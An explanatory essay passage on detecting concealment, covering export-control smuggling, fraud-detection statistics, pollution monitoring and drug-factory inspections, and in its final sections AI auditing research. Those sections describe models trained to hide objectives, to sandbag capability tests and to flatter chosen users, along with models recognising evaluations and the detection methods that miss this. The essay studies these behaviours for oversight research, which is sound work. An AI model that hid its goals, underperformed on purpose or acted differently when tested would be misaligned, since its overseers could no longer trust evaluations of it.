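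An inspector can compare a machine's serial number with the manufacturer's list, but a match only shows that the sticker is right. The dummies did not work, so switching on a few machines chosen at random would have been a better check. The two men also had time to prepare, so somebody at Company-1 must have known that the inspectors were coming. Unannounced visits remove that advantage, and field studies have measured how much difference they make.

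#### What made officials suspicious

The Commerce Department had asked for its hold about four months before the December inspection, so it was already suspicious by then. Neither the Justice Department's announcement nor Bloomberg's account gives the reason for the request. The sales figures had also worried Super Micro's compliance staff. Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending June 2024, and at one point it was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. Reuters had reported in 2024 that banned Nvidia chips were reaching China in servers made by Super Micro and others (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer*).

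If the indictment is right, the scheme began around October 2023 and ran for about 22 months before the Commerce Department intervened. The charges came seven months after that. Super Micro could have stopped the scheme sooner by refusing to ship. Its staff put shipments on hold twice, but prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. At least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, soon after the company lifted its April hold. Liaw was a senior vice-president at the company, but he had no such influence over a hold requested by the government.

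Super Micro's board had also looked into the company's exports after its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in 2024. A director reviewed 11 export transactions that the auditor had noted and found no evidence that anybody at the company had tried to evade export controls, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. The alleged scheme was under way at the time. The review may have been accurate about those 11 shipments, but it could not show that the company's other exports were legal.

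#### The case in October 2026

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea supports the prosecutors' claim that there was a conspiracy, but they still have to prove Liaw's part in it.

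Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). It is unclear how Chang has responded to the charges. Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court.

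Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. Its independent directors examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers. In August they announced that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, or that the company had sold restricted products to banned buyers. They published few details (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. In July, authorities in Taiwan detained four of its staff for questioning in a parallel investigation.

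### Why outside records are harder to control

Brown and Williamson could decide what its staff told the FDA, and it could have destroyed its own memos about Y-1, as Volkswagen employees destroyed files about their software. But it could not have changed an invoice in the customs service's archive without help from an official who had no reason to give it, and even then the Brazilian exporter might have kept a copy.

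Outside bodies also collect records for purposes that give firms a reason to be accurate. A company that wants exclusive rights to a plant has to tell the patent office what is new about it, and what was new about Y-1 was its nicotine content. The company therefore stated in its Brazilian patent application what it later denied in the United States. Records that are secret in one country may also be public in another. At the time, the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, while Brazil published them earlier.

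Regulators can consult such records without alerting the firm. If the FDA had first asked Brown and Williamson for its breeding files, the company would have had time to prepare an answer. An official who already has the invoice can ask an open question and learn something from a false reply.

These advantages depend on the record-keeper being independent. Company-1 was a separate business with its own purchase orders, leases and warehouses, and it stated on paper that the servers had stayed in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, its executives were part of the scheme. Outside records are weak evidence if the firm can choose who keeps them. A supplier's records may also name someone other than the real buyer. Partner Fund Management, a Theranos investor, alleged in a lawsuit that Theranos had secretly bought other makers' laboratory equipment through a shell company. The two sides later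 settled.

Customs records also have gaps. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a business in Bangkok. They also said the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of the final customers, which Alibaba denies. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment. Bloomberg compared the indictment with import records from a commercial data service and found that OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, then climbed in April and May 2025, when the United States was about to require permits for chip sales to Thailand.

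The match supports the prosecutors' chronology, but the records only cover the servers' arrival in Thailand, which the defendants had no reason to hide. The important journey was the next one, in unmarked boxes. Smugglers may also plan around customs from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to China and described a five-point strategy for avoiding customs controls.

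Imports that are too large may be more useful to a regulator than a missing export form. Thousands of working AI servers need a lot of electricity and cooling, so the local power company's bills should show whether a buyer is running them. Nobody has reported that investigators in the Super Micro case used such bills. The bills would be hard to falsify without the power company's help, although a buyer could say that its machines were still in storage, as Company-1 did.

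Records held by others are also useful only if somebody looks at them. The customs service had held the Y-1 invoices since 1992, but a shipment of tobacco to a tobacco company is not suspicious on its own. The invoices became evidence in 1994, when FDA staff knew the plant's name and were asking whether anybody had bred it.

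## How often concealment is found: statistical studies and field experiments

The cases described so far are a poor guide to how often concealment works because all of them came to light, a problem statisticians call selection bias. A firm that hides a product successfully leaves no lawsuit, leak or guilty plea to study. Suppose that ten companies use a tool like Uber's Greyball, employees expose two of them, and nobody learns of the other eight. A researcher who lists the known cases will find that insiders exposed every one, and may conclude that insiders are a reliable safeguard, even though they exposed only a fifth of the companies.

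Researchers can reduce the bias by finding out the truth without waiting for a firm to be caught. Some have used a sudden rise in scrutiny that fell on guilty and innocent firms alike. Others have measured pollution themselves and compared it with what firms or official monitors reported. Most of this work concerns accounting fraud and air pollution, where there are thousands of firms and regular records, so it bears on hidden products only indirectly.

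### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) is the best-known count of who exposes fraud. The three economists started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had brought against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed those that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 frauds, which are only alleged because the companies almost always settled without admitting anything, and the economists could not distinguish intent from gross negligence.

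They then read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who had first exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually named. They checked their chosen dates against share prices and found an average fall of about 20 per cent within two days, which suggests that they had usually picked the right moment.

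The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. The table gives the main groups behind the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
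| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The SEC, which polices securities fraud, exposed about half as many cases as regulators with other duties, such as the FDA. Those regulators sometimes came across a fraud while using their powers for something unrelated to finance. Journalists did better in large cases, and their share rose to almost a quarter when Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by its fines and settlements.

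Employees had the best access to information, but many suffered for speaking up. Of those whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, against 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous suits, which is some evidence that rewards do not attract false claims. However, the comparison is between industries, and the rewards were not assigned at random.

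These shares describe only the frauds that came out, so the 17 per cent exposed by employees is not the chance that an employee will expose any given fraud. The economists acknowledged that they could not see frauds that nobody caught, or those that a company's board stopped so early that the public never heard of them. They may also have undercounted the frauds that employees exposed, since the table would credit a journalist with a fraud that an employee had secretly leaked.

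Tips play a larger role in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) that covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the discovery of 43 per cent of these frauds, more than half of the tips came from employees, and a typical fraud had lasted 12 months, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method, according to the trade newsletter CFO Brew.

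The association's own members investigated all of these cases, so the survey leaves out frauds that employers missed or dealt with quietly without calling in an examiner. It also concerns people who cheat their employers. An employer usually wants to hear about such fraud and may run a hotline for reporting it, whereas a company hiding a product from a regulator wants it to stay hidden. The association's often-repeated figure that organisations lose 5 per cent of revenue to fraud is the examiners' estimate, not a measurement.

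### Arthur Andersen and the frauds nobody had found

To learn how much fraud stays hidden, the same economists studied clients of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, because these companies suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. In October 2001 Enron, an Andersen client, acknowledged an SEC inquiry, and within weeks newspapers were questioning Andersen's work for other companies. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. When it collapsed, all of them had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look hard for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors also looked more closely.

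Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, began from a simple identity. The share of firms that somebody catches committing fraud equals the share that commit it, multiplied by the chance of detection:

share caught = share committing fraud × chance of detection

Researchers can observe only the left-hand side. If 3 per cent of firms are caught, it could be that 3 per cent commit fraud and all of them are caught, or that 30 per cent commit fraud and each has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The economists use two assumptions to distinguish between these possibilities.

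They assumed that before the collapse Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, so any later difference in the share caught must come from a difference in detection. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every existing fraud among Andersen's former clients, so the share caught in that group equals the share committing fraud. Dividing the share caught among other firms by the share caught among Andersen's former clients then gives the chance that a fraud is detected in ordinary conditions.

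The comparison covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. It included only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Companies did not know about the coming scrutiny when they started these frauds, so it could not have deterred them. The economists used four measures of misconduct. The percentages in the table are calculated from their published totals and ratios.

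| Measure | Cases | Former Andersen clients caught | Other firms caught | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed through an auditor | 21 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 14.4% | 4.9% | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder suits | 63 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.52 |

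The assumption of complete exposure is most believable for the first two rows, because new auditors look for exactly this kind of misconduct. They would be much less likely to notice other causes of shareholder suits, such as a secret price-fixing agreement. The economists therefore pooled the first two rows for their best estimate, which is that about one fraud in three comes to light (0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45). Shareholder suits had identified frauds at 3.4 per cent of large companies in an average year. Dividing by 0.33 puts the true figure at about 10 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 14.

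If the new auditors and journalists missed some frauds, the real chance of detection is lower than a third, and more fraud stays hidden. If Andersen had attracted more dishonest clients, the real chance would be higher, because the larger share caught would partly reflect more cheating. The economists compared Andersen's clients with other firms on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's were worse. They also compared frauds discovered between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. This result is also evidence that the new auditors did not merely find frauds that would soon have come out anyway, because former Andersen clients should then have had fewer discoveries in the later period.

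The estimate still rests on small numbers. The row with 21 cases implies seven among Andersen's former clients and 14 elsewhere, so two or three more discoveries would have changed the ratio noticeably. Some of the "undetected" misconduct might also be a difference of opinion, since a nervous new auditor might demand a correction that a relaxed one would regard as a matter of judgement. Other methods give quite different answers. The economists cite one statistical model of chief executives' behaviour that put the chance of detecting manipulated accounts at only 6 per cent.

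Nobody has made a similar estimate for hidden products. The share found may be less than a third, because outside auditors read large listed companies' accounts every year, which is more attention than regulators gave to Volkswagen's software. But it could also be higher, because anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its emissions, while the public can't inspect a company's ledgers.

### Auditors who answer to the firm

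Auditors exposed only about a tenth of the frauds in the 2010 paper, although they had better access than almost anyone else. Their incentives help to explain this. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year or shortly afterwards, compared with 14 to 15 per cent when somebody else exposed it. The ordinary rate among large companies was about 5 per cent. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that honest auditors made up for lost clients by attracting new ones.

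An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they examine, which these figures cannot show. Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the work.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years. The researchers randomly chose an auditor for each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors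 whose readings agreed with the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one slightly under the limit, because it lets the plant pass without looking too good. A regulator could have seen this pattern in its own files without visiting any plants, although the pattern alone could not have shown which reports were false.

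Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants. The new system therefore reduced pollution as well as making the reports more accurate.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, where their pay came from, how their work was checked and eventually their bonuses, all as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. It took place in one state over two years, and firms might find new ways to influence auditors if the system became permanent. But the main comparison is unusually strong because chance alone decided which plants got the new system. The auditors also measured a physical quantity, which a second technician could measure again. An auditor's judgment of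 whether a company has disclosed everything cannot be checked this way.

The Gujarat trial gives reason for caution about reassurance from examiners whom the firm selects. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one of the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The Gujarat results suggest that a firm may not need to do this, because an ordinary auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may already be lenient enough.

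### Pollution on the days without a monitor

Even an accurate monitor can give misleading results if firms know when it will be running. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA allows many monitoring sites to sample particles in the air only once every six days, because daily sampling is expensive, and it publishes the dates in advance. The sampling falls on every day of the week in turn, so the readings should give a fair average if polluters don't adjust their emissions to the schedule.

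*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) tested whether air is cleaner on the days when pollution monitors run, using satellites that measure haze every day. Across the country, at sites monitored once every six days, haze was on average about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the difference. The gap also disappeared at sites where the monitor had closed.

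An average of 1.6 per cent is small, but it includes many places where nobody was adjusting anything. Zou found that suppression was strongest when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking the standard. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, the largest gaps were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest. The tenth of counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing or mining.

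Local governments appear to have played a part. Areas that break the federal standard face stricter rules, and cities issued more public warnings about air quality on monitored days. These warnings, which ask people to take steps such as driving less, are useful on any day, so their timing suggests that some officials were trying to lower the monitor's readings.

The satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere and cannot trace it to a particular chimney, so Zou could show that somebody was adjusting to the monitoring schedule, but not who. A factory that postpones its dirtiest work by a day doesn't have to lie to anyone and may not break any rule, so most of this behaviour probably falls outside the definition of concealment used here. It still defeats the purpose of the monitor, and firms could do it without any software, just by knowing the schedule.

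Some air pollution monitors may also stop recording when bad air is expected. The local agencies that run them have an interest in good results. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for sites that recorded less often when local authorities had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, sampled a third less often on days with a pollution alert, and a search of thousands of monitors found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Missing data can itself be an anomaly if the gaps coincide with pollution alerts. Instruments also fail for ordinary reasons, so these gaps identify places to investigate but do not prove that anybody switched a monitor off.

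### Surprise visits to Indian drug factories

Inspectors can avoid a known schedule by arriving without warning, as FDA investigators do at American drug factories. Abroad, the agency has generally announced its inspections in advance, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Foreign factories therefore had time to prepare. In India the companies also arranged the investigators' travel, and FDA staff spoke of hotel upgrades, golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal, according to an essay by the journalist Katherine Eban on the McGraw Center's *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* page.

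Altaf Lal, who took over the FDA's India office in 2013, proposed making all inspections in India unannounced or at short notice. According to Eban (Newsweek, 2019), Lal's colleague Agrawal booked the investigators' travel through the US embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry. The first surprise visit, to a factory owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy, was planned for a Monday in January 2014. The investigators arrived on Sunday instead and found employees backdating documents. The factory had evidently expected them on Monday, even though the visit was unannounced.

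Eban reported that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious grade, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60 per cent under the programme, which the agency ended in 2015. The increase fits the idea that advance warning had allowed factories to hide problems, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. The FDA did not choose at random which factories would get a surprise visit, and the programme covered the whole country at once, so no Indian factories still received notice for comparison.

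The inspectors may also have changed. In December 2014 the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry body, complained that the quality of FDA inspectors and inspections had "significantly deteriorated" over eight months (Barry, 2014, *IPA says bad inspectors making Indian manufacturers fear visits*). The industry had an obvious interest in blaming the inspectors, but the alliance's spokesman said the same thing was happening in the United States, where surprise visits were nothing new. If he was right, part of the increase came from stricter inspectors and would have happened even with advance notice.

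Later figures do not settle the question. Indian factories received the most serious grade in 26 per cent of inspections in 2014 and in 19 of 145 (13 per cent) in 2023, according to Chemical Industry Digest's *Indian Pharmaceutical Production Units Excel in 2023 US Inspections*, whose figures come from a report by the same alliance and McKinsey. Factories may have improved, partly because of the earlier surprise visits. But the figures combine announced and unannounced inspections, and the FDA may have visited a different mix of factories.

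The FDA could fairly easily run a proper trial by listing the factories due for inspection and choosing at random which ones to notify. Congress ordered a new pilot in India and China, and GAO recommended that the FDA follow leading practices in designing it so that its results would be reliable. By April 2022 surprise visits had resumed in India but not in China, because of covid restrictions, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. In May 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it would extend surprise visits to more foreign factories, arguing that foreign companies had benefited from a double standard. Ending a double standard is a good reason for the change, whatever the size of the effect.

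### How many people can keep a secret

Insiders are the largest single group in the 2010 paper, and it seems natural that a secret becomes harder to keep as more people share it. A calculation with an invented rate illustrates how quickly this could happen. If each person who knows of a hidden product has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it in any year, whatever the others do, the chance that 50 people all stay silent for three years is 0.99 to the power of 150 (50 people times three years), or about 0.22. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore about 78 per cent. If only five people know, it falls to about 14 per cent.

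Both results depend on the 1 per cent, and there is little evidence about the true rate.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the rate at which insiders leak secrets. He wanted to show that the plots imagined by conspiracy theorists could not have stayed secret. He used three real secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. For each, he estimated how many people could have talked and how long the secret had lasted, then calculated the rate that would have given a 50% chance of a leak by that time.

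For PRISM he used 30,000 people and about six years, which gives roughly four chances in a million per person per year. Tuskegee gives nearly the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives about 25 in 100,000. His lowest rate is about 2,400 times smaller than the 1 per cent in the illustration. The table applies each rate to a secret that lasts three years, using the same arithmetic as before.

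| Chance per person per year | 5 people know | 50 people know | 1,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 14% | 78% | almost 100% |
| 0.025% (FBI case) | 0.4% | 4% | 52% |
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.006% | 0.06% | 1% |

Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, a faked moon landing would have come to light within about four years, because he assumed that 411,000 people would have had to know. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. This is hard to reconcile with his own rate, which gives a group of 1,000 only about a 4 per cent chance of a leak in ten years, a risk many firms would accept.

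A writer in the magazine Little Atoms made a more basic criticism, that the mathematics was wrong, and several statisticians agreed. When people who know the secret die, the model recalculates the chance of a leak over the whole period as though they had never known it. The chance that a secret has already leaked can therefore fall over time, which is impossible. Richard Tol, an economist, pointed out in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that statisticians had published sound methods in 1972 for handling risks that change over time. The error does not affect the table, where the number of people stays the same.

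The inputs are a bigger problem for anyone using the rate. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are roughly the whole staff of the National Security Agency, and most of them presumably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 did, the same calculation gives a rate 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose inputs that favored the conspirators, so his figure is better read as a lower limit than as an estimate. But all three of his cases are secrets that came out, and including secrets that never did would lower the rate. With only three cases, it is hard to know which error is larger.

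The Dutch sceptics' site Kloptdatwel notes that Grimes counted only leaks from inside and ignored discovery by outsiders, so the model underestimates how likely secrets are to be exposed. Volkswagen's cheating, for example, was discovered through road tests of its cars. Secrets can also survive a disclosure. After a Theranos employee wrote to New York's regulators, the company went on using its machine for more than a year.

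Both calculations also assume that people decide independently. Colleagues have the same managers and lawyers and often the same fears, so they may all talk or all keep quiet. Suppose that in half of firms each person has a 2 per cent chance of disclosing in a year, and that in the other half nobody would ever disclose. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 50 people will disclose within three years drops from 78 per cent to about 48. A larger group could not raise it above 50 per cent, because in half of the firms nobody would disclose however many people knew.

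The rate at which insiders disclose a secret is unlikely to stay constant either. If 50 people at Volkswagen knew about the software from 2006 to 2015, and each had a steady 1 per cent chance of disclosing it each year, a disclosure would have been about 99 per cent likely. But the company's statement of facts records none to a regulator until August 2015, after more than a year of official questions. A regulator has little control over how many people a firm lets into a secret, but its questions may change how likely those people are to talk.

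## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in AI models

The fraud studies had to estimate how much concealment went undetected. AI researchers can avoid this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking colleagues who do not know what it is to look for it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count failures as well as successes. The examiners in these experiments are given the model, so the results apply only to an overseer who has already found a model and obtained access to it.

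The planted behaviours stand in for two problems. A developer could deliberately train a model to mislead examiners, much as Volkswagen's engineers adapted software to recognise the emissions test. A model could also come to behave differently in tests as an unintended side effect of training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of this. A crude attempt to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and training a model to stop refusing requests may teach it to carry them out badly instead.

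Most experiments plant the hidden behaviour directly, which is more like a dishonest developer building it in than like it arising by accident. Taylor and colleagues think this may make their models harder to catch than models that develop such behaviour by accident. A model that has simply learned to underperform does not have to plan any deception, so the reasoning that many models write out before answering does not reveal the underperformance.

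### Blind searches for planted behaviours

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* in 2025. Its researchers had given a model the objective of earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and had trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. One method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which could reveal things it had learned to withhold as an assistant.

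Three successes out of four is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate. A team can also play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or casting doubt on laws about AI, and the researchers had trained it not to admit this when asked.

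The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess described the behaviour. They ran every combination of target model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another AI model to write many fragments of text, had the target continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave all the results to the investigator. White-box tools, which read or alter the activity inside the network, did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22 per cent, and no tool of either kind beat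 chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

The best tools in the study rely on having the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. Both count as black-box access, but many commercial chat services do not let customers do either, so an outside examiner would still need the developer's help to use these tools. The figures therefore do not show that an ordinary customer could do the job as well as an examiner with full access.

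One of the 14 behaviours closely resembled Uber's Greyball. The model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, and the white-box tools did not help. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, however, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An examiner making a paired comparison has to know what to vary, and here the investigator learned that from the model's own output. Portland's officials had no similar way to learn which accounts Uber's app was avoiding.

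The investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. In one case, a tool's summaries described a model's steadily rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another tool was meant to make the models more honest, but they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent as the investigator followed false leads. A more capable investigator might avoid some of these mistakes. Allowing ten guesses is generous, though, since a regulator that accused a firm of ten things and was right about one would have trouble in court. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow extra training of this kind may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually.

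### Models that hide what they can do

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and add safeguards based on the results. A model that performs below its real ability in these tests is *sandbagging*. Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a game to see whether examiners could detect sandbagging.

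One team of researchers prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tasks unless a particular cue was present, which let the researchers prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion and the third was a small model padded out to look larger. An opposing team of three or four people received the models with their test scores and a small trusted model for comparison. It had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also train them.

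The table gives the examiners' final confidence that each model was sandbagging. To win, they needed at least 90 per cent for both sandbaggers and no more than 50 per cent for the honest models.

| Model | What the examiners did not know | Before they could train it | After they could train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
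| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The examiners classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while guessing would have got two or three right. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. Even their correct verdict on Oak relied heavily on a task on which Oak was performing normally.

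Cedar escaped detection partly because its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like those of a model doing its best. The honest models' odd habits also helped to hide it. The examiners had a probe, a simple statistical classifier for detecting signs of deception in a network's internal activity. It correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tasks, but it also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the team did not trust it enough to rely on it.

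When the examiners trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply across the whole test. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking task, but the researchers later found that it would have worked there too. Training on other tasks did not restore a hidden ability, so an examiner has to guess which ability is missing and must already have a correct example of it.

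The same training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. A regulator trying to show concealment needs that proof, but an examiner who only wants to know how dangerous a model is may not, because the score after training shows this. Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of examiners. Their sandbaggers may also be easier to restore by training than a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

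### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness can arise without researchers planting it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

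Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Models judged real conversations differently depending on which AI model had taken part in them, so a ranking of models by evaluation awareness can change with the choice of transcripts. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The method also relies on models answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

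A model can become more likely to recognise tests while a company trains it for other purposes. In September 2025 the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent across training. The two companies used different tests, so the figures cannot be used to tell which model was more aware.

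Outside examiners have had trouble interpreting the results of these tests. Apollo tested Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that its low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic said that its safety assessment still held, but that its tests urgently needed to be more realistic. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, citing one of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

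#### Recognition that the model does not mention

A model that stops mentioning tests can still notice them. The UK institute asked two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent, yet the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, use these figures to argue that counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it notices. An examiner who relied on such counts would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware than Opus 4.5.

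Developers have started to look inside the model instead. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it privately considered whether it was in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the blogger hugobowne, this awareness appeared only inside the model in 6.5 per cent of conversation turns and was expressed in words, with or without internal signs, in 1.1 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were unclear. Anthropic judged the rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

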